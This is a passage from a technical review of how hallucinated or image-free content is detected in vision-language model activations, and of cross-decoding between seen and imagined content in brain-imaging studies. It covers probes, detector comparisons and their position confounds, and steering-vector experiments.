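| MedXpertQA | 63.2% | 70.4% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| All three | 59.0% | 72.7% | 70.4% | 72.8% |

The two-layer network scored 7 to 14 points higher than the logistic probe. The linear concatenated probe gained nearly as much, so some of the advantage may come from information spread over several layers rather than from a nonlinear encoding. Naive Bayes scored higher still, which suggests that the stronger probes were picking up the wording of the answers. The contrastive pairs removed much of this wording signal, and the nonlinear probe's advantage disappeared with it. A gap between linear and nonlinear probes is therefore weak evidence about how the network encodes groundedness unless the experiment controls for wording.

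### The proposed split into two kinds of mirage

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In "spurious image" mirages, the model constructs false visual content internally and answers from it. In "textual bias" mirages, it answers from patterns in the text without any such content. If each kind had its own direction, a single probe would do worse on a mixture of the two, which could explain why accuracy is higher on VQA-RAD than on the other benchmarks.

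They offer two further observations. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the mirage-producing questions in VQA-RAD required an image, against 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the question helps a model toward the correct answer $a^*$ when it has no image:

$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_{\emptyset})$$

Here $Q_{\emptyset}$ is the bare prompt "What is the answer?". For Ovis, this Prior Harnessing Index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The negative score means that, on average, VQA-RAD questions made the correct answer less likely than the bare prompt did. On this account, the model has to invent an image for these questions because their text offers too little help.

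One of the team's tests gives the idea little support. They trained separate Qwen probes on questions that did and did not seem to need an image. If these questions produce different kinds of mirage with different directions, each probe should do well on its own kind and poorly on the other. But the probe trained on image-free questions scored 60.0% on those questions and 61.4% on image-reliant ones. The team attributes this to a mismatch between a person's judgment of whether a question needs an image and the model's. That may be true, but then the GPT-5-mini labels are not evidence for the split.

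VQA-RAD also differs from the other two benchmarks in simpler ways. It covers a single medical field and has yes/no and free-form questions, while the others are multiple choice. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the split as a hypothesis and did not test it by intervening on the activations. They also did not test their probes across benchmarks, which could have shown whether the same direction works on all three.

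### Detectors of object hallucination

More studies have looked for object hallucinations in captions, where the labels are simpler. Researchers usually take photographs from MS COCO, a dataset with annotations for 80 kinds of object, and use a program called CHAIR to match the words in each caption against the annotated objects. CHAIR makes some errors, such as mistaking the color orange for the fruit. Its labels also show only whether an object is present, not what led the model to mention it.

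Detectors give each named object a score, and researchers often report AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated object receives a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one, so 50% is chance. Chen, Yang and colleagues, in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026), compared seven detectors that need no training on labeled activations:

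| Signal | Detector | Evidence that an object is real |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Negative log-likelihood | The model gave the object's word a high probability |
| Token confidence | Entropy | The model had few plausible alternatives |
| Attention | SVAR | The object's word attends strongly to the image tokens |
| Attention | PAS | The object's word attends little to the caption so far |
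| Hidden states | Internal Confidence | Some image token's activation predicts the object's word |
| Hidden states | Contextual Lens | The word's activation resembles that of some image token |
| Hidden states | GLSim | The word's activation resembles those of relevant image tokens and of the prompt's last token |

Internal Confidence uses the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation to see which words it favors.

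Probes trained on labeled data can outperform these scores. In *TruthLens*, Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026) took the last-layer activations for real and hallucinated objects in captions of 5,000 COCO images. A linear classifier separated the two groups clearly, while word probabilities separated them poorly. The team repeated the analysis at every layer and found that separation improved most in the middle layers, where other studies have found the most information passing between image and text.

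Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models so that this information could be read from their output probabilities. They chose a special token that the model almost never produces and trained its log-probability, just before each object's word, to be higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones. A penalty kept the rest of the model's behavior close to the original. On COCO, this log-probability separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC between 90.6% and 93.1% for five models. Without the fine-tuning, the AUROC was only about 35% in the two models they checked, so the training created this signal.

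### Support from the image and from the caption

A hallucinated toothbrush in a bathroom may score well on many of these signals because it fits the scene. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, try to separate the support an object gets from the image from the support it gets from the text already written. Their score combines two parts:

$$s(o) = \alpha\,VE(o) + (1-\alpha)\,VR(o), \qquad VR(o) = \frac{S_{\text{img}}(o)}{S_{\text{img}}(o) + S_{\text{text}}(o)}$$

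Visual Evidence, $VE$, measures how well the object's activation matches the context, and is lowered if the logit lens shows little sign of the object in the image tokens. Visual Reliance, $VR$, compares $S_{\text{img}}$, the similarity between the object's word and the image tokens that favor it, with $S_{\text{text}}$, the word's average similarity to the most closely related earlier words in the caption. The toothbrush gets a low $VR$. A ski wrongly named in a skateboarding picture gets a low $VE$ but a high $VR$, because the picture contains poles.

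Across four models, the combined score averaged an AUROC of 84.9% on COCO and 83.9% on Pascal VOC, another photograph dataset. The best competing detector averaged 81.3% and 80.8%.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also replaced the image with a blank one while keeping the caption and its labels. AUROC fell from 86.2% to 71.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 83.8% to 61.9% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which shows that the score depends on the image. The remaining accuracy must come from something other than the image, because a blank image contains no information about which objects were in the original.

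Caption length is one possible source. $S_{\text{text}}$ averages over the 10 or so most similar earlier words, and having more earlier words to choose from can only keep that average the same or raise it. Objects named late will therefore tend to get a lower $VR$, and hallucinated objects tend to come late. The team's other check, removing the preceding text, doesn't settle this because it sets $S_{\text{text}}$ to zero. That makes $VR$ almost exactly 1 for every object, so its fall to 50% AUROC follows from the formula.

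### Position in the caption as a confound

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, show how position can even reverse a finding about attention. In captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, real objects receive more attention to the image on average than hallucinated ones. At most individual positions in the caption, however, hallucinated objects receive as much or more. An invented example shows how both can be true:

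| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Share named early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Attention to the image declines as the caption grows, and hallucinations are concentrated near the end, so a detector that uses average attention may be measuring little more than position in the caption. Repetition causes a similar problem. Models repeat mentions of real objects more often than hallucinated ones, and they attend less to the image in later mentions.

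Zohrabi and colleagues deal with this by training two models. One, $f$, uses attention and confidence along with position and repetition, but trains on data rebalanced so that position and repetition alone do not predict the label. The other, $g$, uses only position and repetition, with their natural frequencies. If both give the probability that an object is real, the combined estimate is

$$p = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

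Suppose the internal signals give $f = 0.6$. The estimate is 0.97 for an object named early, with $g = 0.95$, and 0.5 for one named late, with $g = 0.4$. An investigator can thus see how much of the estimate comes from the internal signals and how much from the form of the caption.

The detector reached 90.0% accuracy and 93.5% AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Calling every object real would have scored over 84% accuracy. The figures for competing methods come from other papers that used different image samples, including one chosen to provoke hallucinations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. When the team used the detector to clean up captions, an average of 19.4% of captions still contained a hallucinated object. This rose to 36.1% without the position and repetition features but only to 22.0% without the detailed attention features, so much of the detector's effect came from caption statistics.

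### Changes of model, prompt and dataset

Chen and colleagues asked how well a detector would do if it used position and nothing else. They scored each object by the place of its first token in the caption and compared this with the seven detectors on 5,000 COCO images and six models. The table gives AUROC for three of the models:

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
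| Position alone | 83.2% | 73.9% | 72.2% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 72.2% | 66.5% | 65.4% |
| Internal Confidence | 74.8% | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| Contextual Lens | 82.3% | 67.4% | 53.9% |
| GLSim | 82.8% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| SVAR | 81.4% | 79.3% | 76.2% |
| PAS | 83.4% | 77.1% | 74.9% |

Position alone nearly matches the best detector on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Dividing position by caption length raises the score to 84.6%, higher than all seven detectors. Some detectors clearly beat position on the other two models, but none is best on all three. GLSim scores 18 points lower on Qwen than on LLaVA, and Contextual Lens is close to chance on Gemma. These figures may also overstate how well a detector with fixed settings would transfer between models, because the team tuned settings such as the layer separately for most models.

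A detector can match the accuracy of an object's position without using position. To test whether detectors use it, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it earlier in the text, and measured how far its hallucination score fell. They then replaced the same sentences with neutral text, which removed their meaning but kept the object in place. From the difference, they attributed 98% of the fall in PAS to position, 93% for SVAR, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. Internal Confidence did not change because it uses only the image tokens.

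SVAR and PAS also kept most of their performance when a blank gray image replaced the photograph. Negative log-likelihood, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below, so they depended on the image.

The team then kept the same model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, and the same kind of photographs, but changed the instruction to ask for the smallest and least obvious things first. Hallucinations appeared earlier in the captions, and SVAR and PAS, which had been two of the best detectors for this model, fell to near chance. Detectors that compare activations held up better.

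Changing the dataset lowers performance too. Wu and colleagues trained TruthLens only on COCO and tested it on Objects365, which has 365 kinds of object. AUROC fell from 91.5% to 71.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 90.6% to 77.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. GLSim, which has no comparable training stage, fell by 12 and 11 points on the same models, so Objects365 is probably harder in general. TruthLens's larger drop on Qwen suggests that some of what it learned was specific to COCO.

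Internal signals do contain information beyond position. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on position and all seven detectors. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that gives more weight to finding the rare hallucinations, was 0.71, compared with 0.51 for position alone. SVAR and PAS contributed almost none of this gain. The study did not include VisER, HaloProbe or TruthLens, so VisER and TruthLens in particular still need to be compared with a position-only baseline on the same captions.

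### Source, correctness, uncertainty and use

Even a probe that survives these tests may be reading something other than source. Suppose a model captions a photograph of a kitchen:

| | Object is in the photograph | Object is not in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| **Content came from the image** | It sees a kettle and names it | It mistakes a jug for a kettle |
| **Content came from the weights or the text** | It assumes there is a kettle and is right | It assumes there is a kettle and is wrong |

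Object hallucination labels distinguish the table's columns, which concern correctness, but a source probe has to distinguish its rows, which concern where the answer came from. The labels in *Mirage Probes* come closer to this, although they can't show whether a model used the image when it could have guessed the answer without it.

Chen and colleagues roughly separated the two cells in the right-hand column by giving the model its own caption with a blank image and checking whether it would still produce the hallucinated word. If it did, they classed the hallucination as language-based. On language-based hallucinations, detectors that use internal signals clearly beat those that use token confidence. They had no consistent advantage on the others, which include most visual mistakes. These results are consistent with a signal related to source, but position could also explain them, since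 position alone beat token confidence on some language-based hallucinations.

A probe trained on the unmatched Ovis data for VQA-RAD could also succeed by detecting confidence. In those data, hedging phrases were 22 points less common in mirage-like answers than in non-mirage ones, even though the model had the image in both cases. Ruling out this explanation would require confident and hesitant examples in every cell of the table.

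Nor does a successful probe show that the model uses what the probe finds. Wu and colleagues argue that it largely does not, because the output probabilities separate real from hallucinated objects so much less well than the activations do. That comparison favors the activations, since they had a trained classifier and the probabilities did not. The team also measured how strongly the output layer $W$ responds to $v$, the average difference between activations for real and hallucinated objects:

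$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert Wv \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert_F \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The ratio for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.024, which they interpret as weak alignment. But a typical random direction in that model's 4,096-dimensional activation space would give about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. The output layer therefore responds somewhat more to $v$ than to a typical random direction, so the small ratio is not evidence that the model ignores $v$.

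Changing a model's activations or weights tests more directly whether the model uses the information a probe detects. *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering* (Ali, Zoabi and Wolf, 2025) reports fewer hallucinations after altering model weights to damp the directions along which truthful and hallucinated captions of the same image differ most. Those directions affect the output, but the captions also differ in their words, so the directions may not represent whether the content came from the image.

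## Testing whether a decoder trained on present inputs reads absent ones

Cross-decoding tests for what shown and recalled content have in common, whereas a source probe tests for a difference between them. If a decoder trained to tell shown dogs from shown zebras also works when the animals are only recalled or imagined, the two conditions share at least part of a code for the animal.

The method comes from brain imaging, and *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviews its early uses there. Much of the evidence comes from recordings of people's brain activity while they looked at things and while they imagined them.

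### The procedure

1. Record activity for the same objects in both conditions, with equal numbers of each object.
2. Train a decoder on some of the shown trials and test it on the rest. This gives the within-condition accuracy.
3. Apply the same decoder, without retraining, to the recalled trials.
4. Reverse the direction: train on recalled trials, then test on other recalled trials and on shown ones.
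5. Repeat this for each region and moment in a brain, or for each layer and position in a network.
6. Repeat the analysis with shuffled labels to find out what accuracy chance alone would produce, and correct for the number of places tested.

A decoder can be tested at a different time or layer from the one it was trained on. Because imagining may be slower than seeing, researchers often train a decoder on brain activity from one moment and test it on all the others, a method called temporal generalization. The equivalent in a neural network is to train the decoder on one layer, such as layer 20, and test it on another, such as layer 30.

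Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting both directions separately, since otherwise researchers can pick the better one.

### A worked example

Suppose three numbers in an activation depend on the animal. The first is the same whether a given animal is shown or recalled, the second carries visual detail that only a picture supplies, and the third depends on the animal only when it is recalled.

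| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown dog | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Shown zebra | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Recalled dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recalled zebra | −1 | 0 | −1 |

These are averages. On single trials each number varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2. Given enough training data, a linear decoder weights each number by how much it differs between the animals, which leads to these accuracies:

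| | Tested on shown animals | Tested on recalled animals |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on shown animals** | 94% | 56% |
| **Trained on recalled animals** | 64% | 76% |

The decoder trained on shown animals barely beats chance on recalled ones, even though the first number encodes the animal identically in both. It relies mostly on the second number, which is pure noise in recalled trials. A decoder restricted to the first number would score 69% in all four tests. Transfer accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much two conditions share. Kaplan and colleagues make the same point about voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. They note that the voxels that best separate objects within one condition may not be the ones that separate them across both.

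Transfer in the example is also unequal (56% in one direction and 64% in the other), even though the shared component is the same in both. With noisy data, only the larger figure might reach statistical significance, which would make the transfer look one-way.

If we add a fourth number that averages 5 in shown trials and −5 in recalled trials for both animals, the accuracies above stay the same. The animal decoders give this number no weight because it does not differ between dogs and zebras. A source probe that used only this number would be right 99% of the time. A decoder trained on shown animals can therefore work on recalled ones even when a separate signal marks which trials were shown and which were recalled.

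A mark of source can also hide a shared code. If recalling anything lowered the first number by 5, a decoder restricted to that number would label almost every recalled animal a zebra. Its accuracy on recalled trials would fall from 69% to 51%, even though recalled dogs would still score higher than recalled zebras. Subtracting each condition's average before testing removes this shift.

| Result | What an investigator may conclude | What remains open |
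|---|---|---|
| Transfer in both directions | Some activity distinguishes the objects in the same way in both conditions | Whether the network or brain also marks source, and whether the shared content is visual or more abstract |
| Transfer in one direction | The conditions probably share something | Whether noise or the decoder's weights caused the asymmetry |
| No transfer, although both conditions are decodable | The decoders relied on different activity | Whether there is also a shared component that they missed |
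| No transfer, and recalled objects are not decodable at all | Nothing about the format of recalled content | Whether the recordings captured any recalled content |

A decoder that fails to transfer in one study may succeed in another, as happened in research on hand movements. Kaplan and colleagues describe an experiment by Dinstein and colleagues in which people made or watched the gestures of rock, paper, scissors. Activity in the anterior intraparietal sulcus distinguished the gestures in each condition, but decoders did not transfer between conditions, possibly because separate but intermixed groups of neurons handled making and watching. Oosterhof and colleagues later found transfer between performed and observed actions in the same region, possibly because they selected voxels better. In another experiment by the same group, a decoder trained on imagined actions worked on performed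 ones, but the reverse failed.

### Imagined letters and objects

Early studies of visual imagery used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Kaplan and colleagues describe one in which Stokes and colleagues had people look at the letters X and O and then imagine them. A decoder trained on seen letters could classify imagined ones from activity in the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects. In a follow-up, decoders trained on letters shown at several places in the visual field also worked on imagined letters, so the code shared by seeing and imagining did not depend on an exact location.

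Reddy and colleagues extended the result to tools, food, faces and buildings. Their decoders transferred from perception to imagery, and from imagery to perception, in the ventral temporal cortex, a higher visual area.

These results establish that seeing and imagining share a code, but not how visual that code is. Someone who sees an X and someone who imagines one may both think of the letter's name, and the decoder could be reading that, although the regions involved make a visual code plausible. A stronger test would be whether a decoder can tell apart two imagined pictures that have the same name.

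### When imagined content appears

Functional MRI is too slow to show the order in which representations form. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields, can track activity millisecond by millisecond.

*Decoding Images in the Mind's Eye* (Shatek, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2019) tested EEG decoders with two pictures of Santa Claus and two of the Sydney Harbour Bridge. Sixteen people saw all four in random order, received a number telling them which to imagine, and clicked when they had begun. From 88 milliseconds after a picture appeared, decoders could tell whether it showed Santa or the bridge. No decoder could do this for imagined pictures, either across the group or in any individual. Decoders trained on each moment of seeing also failed when tested on every moment of imagining.

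The recordings contained no readable imagery, so the failed transfer is not evidence that seeing and imagining use different codes. Participants usually knew which picture to imagine, since they identified it correctly in 92% of trials. Timing is a more likely problem. They took 3.2 seconds on average to click (SD 1.9 seconds), so the same stage of imagining could have fallen at quite different moments in different trials. Shatek and colleagues also used only 64 electrodes, whereas an earlier MEG experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, which had distinguished imagined faces from imagined houses, used 256 channels. In that experiment, imagined content appeared later than seen content and was more spread out in time, and individual pictures within a category were still hard to distinguish.

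*Overlapping neural representations for the position of visible and imagined objects* (Robinson, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2020) reports a later EEG experiment in which a black disc moved through six positions in a regular order, with a steadily paced tone at each step. The disc then disappeared while the tones continued, and participants imagined it still moving. The decoders learned the positions from separate sequences in which the disc jumped at random, so they could not succeed simply by learning the regular order.

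In the 16 people whose data the team analyzed, these decoders could read the position of the visible disc from 76 milliseconds after it appeared. They could also read the imagined position, but less accurately and only from about 152 milliseconds after the tone. They could separate imagined positions on opposite sides of the circle but had little success with neighboring ones.

Time generalization showed rather different timing. Imagined positions were easiest to read with decoders trained on activity from more than 300 milliseconds after a disc appeared, and these decoders worked best at about the moment of the tone. A pattern typical of a late stage of seeing was therefore already present when the imagined step was due. Anticipation explains this well, because the participants knew where the disc would go next. However, the decoders may have read spatial attention rather than an image of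 a disc, since the instructions also told participants to move their attention to each position. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that imagery and spatial attention are hard to separate.

### The disagreement over early visual cortex

Researchers disagree about whether imagery uses the early visual cortex, which includes V1, the first area of the cortex to process most input from the eyes. Reddy and colleagues found no transfer there for the four kinds of object they tested. Albers and colleagues found transfer there between seeing, imagining and remembering gratings (striped patterns). Cichy and colleagues, whose study Kaplan and colleagues also describe, found that seeing and imagining share a code for an object's location in both early and higher areas, but for its category only in higher areas.

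The kind of content could explain much of this pattern. Early visual cortex represents stripes and locations in detail, while higher areas represent categories. *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory* (Lee and Baker, 2016) makes a similar argument about things people hold briefly in memory. In an experiment it describes, people remembered an object to match it with either a fragment of an object or another object of the same kind. When they needed its visual details, the object was decodable from visual areas but not from the prefrontal cortex. When they needed only its name or category, the reverse was true. If the task determines where the brain holds absent content, there may be no general answer to whether early visual cortex holds it.

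A result from V1 is harder to explain this way. Bergmann, Petro and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical depth profiles in primary visual cortex for illusory and imaginary experiences*, asked people selected for strong imagery to look at a red or green disc or to imagine one. A powerful scanner with voxels 0.8 millimeters across let them divide V1 into six depths. V1 receives input from the eyes mainly in its middle layers and feedback from other areas mainly in its deep and superficial layers.

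In an experiment with 16 participants, decoders could identify imagined color only at the deepest level, with 60% accuracy. In a second experiment with 10 participants, they reached 60% at the two deepest levels. Seen color was decodable at every depth. When an illusion made people see a colored square that wasn't there, decoders could identify the illusory color near the surface with 59% accuracy, and decoders trained on it could also identify real color there. Decoders trained on either imagined or seen color failed on the other.

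Bergmann and colleagues therefore suggest that imagery in V1 may be more distinct from perception than illusions are. That would fit the idea that the brain marks the source of content by where it is represented, since the illusion looks real and the imagined disc does not. But each person contributed only 36 blocks of imagery, 18 for each color, and accuracy within imagery was only 60%, so transfer accuracy of 55% could easily go undetected. The difference in depth has better support, because an analysis of both experiments found that accuracy changed with depth differently for imagery and illusion (p < 0.001), although some individuals also had decodable imagery near the surface.

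The failed transfer still conflicts with the earlier success with gratings. Bergmann and colleagues note that participants in the earlier study mentally rotated the gratings, which may use V1 differently from imagining a still disc. They also cite evidence against a simple link between activity in superficial layers and how real an experience seems. In another study, visual expectations raised activity only in deep layers, yet strong expectations are thought to underlie hallucinations.

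### Decoding imagined scenes through the features of AI models

A classifier for X and O can only output "X" or "O". To decode complex scenes, researchers can instead train a decoder to predict the features that an artificial network computes for a picture or its caption. They then choose the candidate scene whose features are closest to the prediction.

Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, scanned six people who each saw more than 8,000 photographs and captions. They trained some decoders on brain activity from only photographs or only captions, and others, which they call modality-agnostic, on both. Each person also memorized three captions before scanning and, during the experiment, imagined the scene each one described about 26 times, for ten seconds at a time.

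The team measured how often the predicted features were closer to the correct scene than to a wrong one, so chance was 50%.

| Training data | Accuracy on imagined scenes |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 69.4% |
| Captions | 70.0% |
| Both | 72.5% |

None of the three decoders was trained on imagery, so all three results show successful transfer. The decoder trained on captions did as well as the one trained on photographs, which suggests that much of the shared content was conceptual. This is unsurprising because participants had learned the scenes from captions. The combined decoder did only slightly better than the other two, and its advantage may come from having more training data rather than from mixing pictures and words. Each person imagined only three scenes, so it is unclear how well the result generalizes.

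Nikolaus and colleagues standardized the predictions for imagined scenes separately from those for seen ones, and accuracy was much lower without this step. Like the subtraction in the worked example, standardizing removes any overall shift between the conditions. This helps a decoder find shared content, but it could also remove the information that marks a scene as imagined, since that information might be a shift common to all imagined scenes. An investigator who wants to find both needs the original values for a separate source probe.

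The team then repeated the decoding in small patches across the brain. They counted a patch as sharing a code between pictures and words only if the combined decoder worked on both photographs and captions, and each specialized decoder worked on the other's material. The second condition matters because a combined decoder could learn one set of features for photographs and another for captions. Shared patches were widespread, especially in the left hemisphere, and overlapped with places where imagined scenes could be decoded. Imagery could also be decoded in parts of the early visual cortex. But the main task might have increased the sharing, because participants had to judge whether a caption matched the photograph before it, which could have led them to picture what they read.

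Transfer was again unequal. Decoders trained on captions reached 73.3% on photographs, while those trained on photographs reached 68.0% on captions. This may be because decoders trained on photographs rely on visual detail that captions do not evoke, as the worked example suggests.

### Signal strength and judgments of reality

If seeing and imagining share a code, people need some other way to tell them apart. On the signal-strength account, the brain combines the seen and imagined signals for the same content and treats the result as real if it is strong enough:

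$$a_{\text{seen}} + a_{\text{imagined}} + \varepsilon > \theta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is noise and $\theta$ is a reality threshold. The account predicts particular mistakes as well as weaker decoder output for imagined objects. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a faint real grating gives a signal of 0.7. The grating alone will usually go unnoticed, but imagining the same grating with a strength of 0.4 will push the total over the threshold. The behavioral study of gratings in moving noise, described earlier, found such an effect.

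Brain recordings support the idea that the two signals mix. In *Voluntary control of semantic neural representations by imagery with conflicting visual stimulation*, Fukuma, Yanagisawa and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain in patients with epilepsy. They used videos to train decoders that turn brain activity into a vector representing the meaning of a scene. In one experiment, a computer decoded four patients' brain activity in real time and showed them the image whose vector was closest to the decoded one. The patients tried to bring up a word, a landscape or a face by imagining it, and they were able to steer the display. If the decoded content had depended only on the image on the screen, the display would have tended to stay in the same category.

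In another experiment, 13 patients looked at an image from one category while imagining another. For categories that patients had been able to control, the decoded vector moved toward the imagined category. We cannot tell from a vector halfway between a landscape and a face which one the person saw, so a content decoder cannot replace a source decoder.

Robinson and colleagues measured strength more directly, by estimating how strongly the EEG signal indicated the disc's correct position. The signal was stronger for the visible disc than for the imagined one from about 100 to 276 milliseconds. This fits the account, but differences in timing could also explain it. If imagining started slightly earlier in some trials than in others, averaging across trials would make it look weak even if it was strong in every trial.

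The results from V1 are harder to reconcile with the account, because a single shared signal with a threshold does not explain why imagined color was decodable at one depth and illusory color at another. The account could still be right about higher areas, or about how the brain combines signals from many places. Testing it requires trials in which people are unsure whether something is real, so that researchers can check whether the strength of the neural signal predicts each judgment. Robinson and colleagues' experiment did not include such trials, because participants knew the disc had gone.

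### Text and image directions in one network

Artificial networks allow a more direct test of whether present and absent inputs share a representation. An investigator can find a direction in activation space under one condition, add it to activations in the other, and see whether the output changes as expected.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, did this with three models that generate both text and images, token by token, using the same weights. For each of eight concepts they made 100 pairs of sentences ("a person is happy" and "a person is sad") and 100 pairs of edited images that differed in the same way. They calculated a direction from each set by averaging the differences between the activations in each pair:

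$$v = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Each pair consists of two texts or two images, so any signal that only marks the input as text or image cancels out. The team then added the text direction while the model generated images, and the image direction while it generated text. A judge model compared the results with unaltered outputs without being told which was which.

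In one model, UniAR, text directions had on average 84% of the effect of image directions on images in the middle layers, and image directions had 74% of the effect of text directions on text. The other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, gave ratios above 100% for text directions applied to images, but these ratios are inflated because the image directions used for comparison were weak in those models.

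Transfer varied by concept. Emotion directions worked about equally well from text to images and from images to text. For size, text directions averaged 112% of the normal effect on images, while image directions averaged 32% on text. Directions for left and right failed in almost every case, and they had little effect even in their own modality.

Text and image activations were clearly separated throughout, yet directions that transferred well tended to point the same way. This is a real instance of the worked example's fourth number, where the activations share content but also carry a clear mark, in this case of modality.

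However, this experiment varied the modality of the content, not its source. Both directions came from perception-like states, because the sentence "a person is happy" is in the input just as an image of a happy person is. The experiment shows that words and pictures share content directions that affect the output, at least in models trained to generate both. To extend it to recall, an investigator could take a dog direction from photographs and test it on prompts that mention barking but contain neither the word "dog" nor a picture of a dog.

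### Prompts to see or hear

A language model trained only on text has no images to compare with its recalled content, but researchers can compare its activations with those of a separate vision model. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave Qwen3 models captions preceded by a cue to imagine seeing or hearing what the captions described. They compared the resulting activations with those of DINOv2, a vision model, for the matching images, and with those of BEATs, an audio model, for the matching sounds.

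The activations of different models cannot be compared number by number, so Wang and colleagues compared neighborhoods:

$$\text{Align} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k(i) \cap N'_k(i)|}{k}$$

$N_k(i)$ is the set of $k$ captions that the language model represents most similarly to caption $i$, and $N'_k(i)$ is the corresponding set for the vision or audio model. If a dog caption and its photograph share 3 of their 10 nearest neighbors, that item's score is 0.3.

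When Qwen3-32B only read the caption, both cues lowered alignment. When it then wrote 128 tokens and its activations were averaged over them, the "see" cue raised alignment with the vision model and lowered it with the audio model. The "hear" cue did the opposite.

The model's text explains much of this. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" and no cue, it wrote about where the dish comes from, and one of the caption's nearest neighbors was a species of skink. With the "see" cue, it described fried rice and omelette, and the neighbors were other foods. Removing sensory words from the generated text lowered alignment. Adding random visual words to the captions also lowered it, so the details had to suit the scene.

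The model supplied those details from its weights, so they are recalled content when they first arise. But once the model has written "omelette", the word is part of its input, and later activations that represent it are perception-like. An average over the whole continuation mixes the two. The result therefore shows that a text model stores information about how things look and can write it down, but not that a cue to imagine seeing something produces an internal image.

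Similar neighborhoods are also weaker evidence than successful cross-decoding. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of human and monkey brains. In both, activity for bananas resembles activity for carrots more than activity for faces, and this holds even if the two species use entirely different patterns for a banana.

### Where the comparison with brains fails

In people, imagery seems to begin in higher brain areas and travel back toward earlier ones. Robinson and colleagues cite evidence from Breedlove and colleagues (2020) that activity during imagery fits a generative model, in which higher areas supply content to lower ones through feedback. Breedlove and colleagues also found that imagery had lower spatial resolution than perception, as we would expect if early areas receive imagined content from higher areas with coarser maps. This is consistent with the decoders having trouble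 separating neighboring positions of an imagined disc. A follow-up to the MEG experiment on faces and houses also suggested that imagery runs through the stages of perception in reverse.

A standard transformer cannot send information from later layers back to earlier ones within one forward pass. In most language models, each position can also attend only to itself and earlier positions. If a photograph of a car comes before the instruction "imagine a dog", the activations at the image tokens will be the same whatever the instruction says. A failure to decode the dog from those tokens would result from the model's design, so it would not be evidence about how the model represents imagined things. Putting the instruction before the photograph makes the test informative, because the instruction can then affect the activations at the image tokens.

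The only such route is through generated text, because each new token enters the first layer on the next pass. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the cues raised alignment only when the model continued generating text.

Investigators can record every activation in a network exactly and repeat a run as often as they like, so they cannot blame a failed transfer on weak sensors or wandering attention, as they might in a human study. But they can still look in the wrong layer. In the Gemma experiment described at the start, information from a picture had reached the text positions by layer 25 of 62. A model that has to work out "dog" from a clue about barking might not represent the dog until a later layer. A decoder trained on shown dogs at layer 25 should therefore be tested on recalled dogs at every layer, just as Robinson and colleagues tested theirs at every moment.

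## Detecting content the model holds without being shown it

Cross-decoding can succeed only if the activations contain recalled content, so an investigator first has to find some. The best places to look are positions where the input does not supply the content. Suppose a representation of a dog appears in the activations while a model copies a sentence about a painting. The sentence did not supply it, so it must have come from an earlier instruction, the weights, or a plan for what to write next.

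### Three ways to read an activation

The simplest method measures how closely an activation $h$ points in the same direction as a concept direction $v_c$:

$$\cos(h, v_c) = \frac{h \cdot v_c}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v_c \rVert}$$

The cosine lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the length of either vector, which helps because activations differ greatly in length between layers. Typical values are small. For example, if an activation of length 10 contains a dog component of length 1 and the rest is at right angles to it, the cosine is 0.1.

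Another method reads the activation out as words, as some hallucination detectors do with the logit lens. That lens assumes that a word has the same direction in the middle of the network as at the end, and in earlier layers it often returns noise. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They calculate how a small change to an activation at layer $L$ would shift the final-layer activations at the same position and all later ones, and average the answer over 1,000 prompts:

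$$J_L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial h_t^{(L)}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_L h)\big)$$

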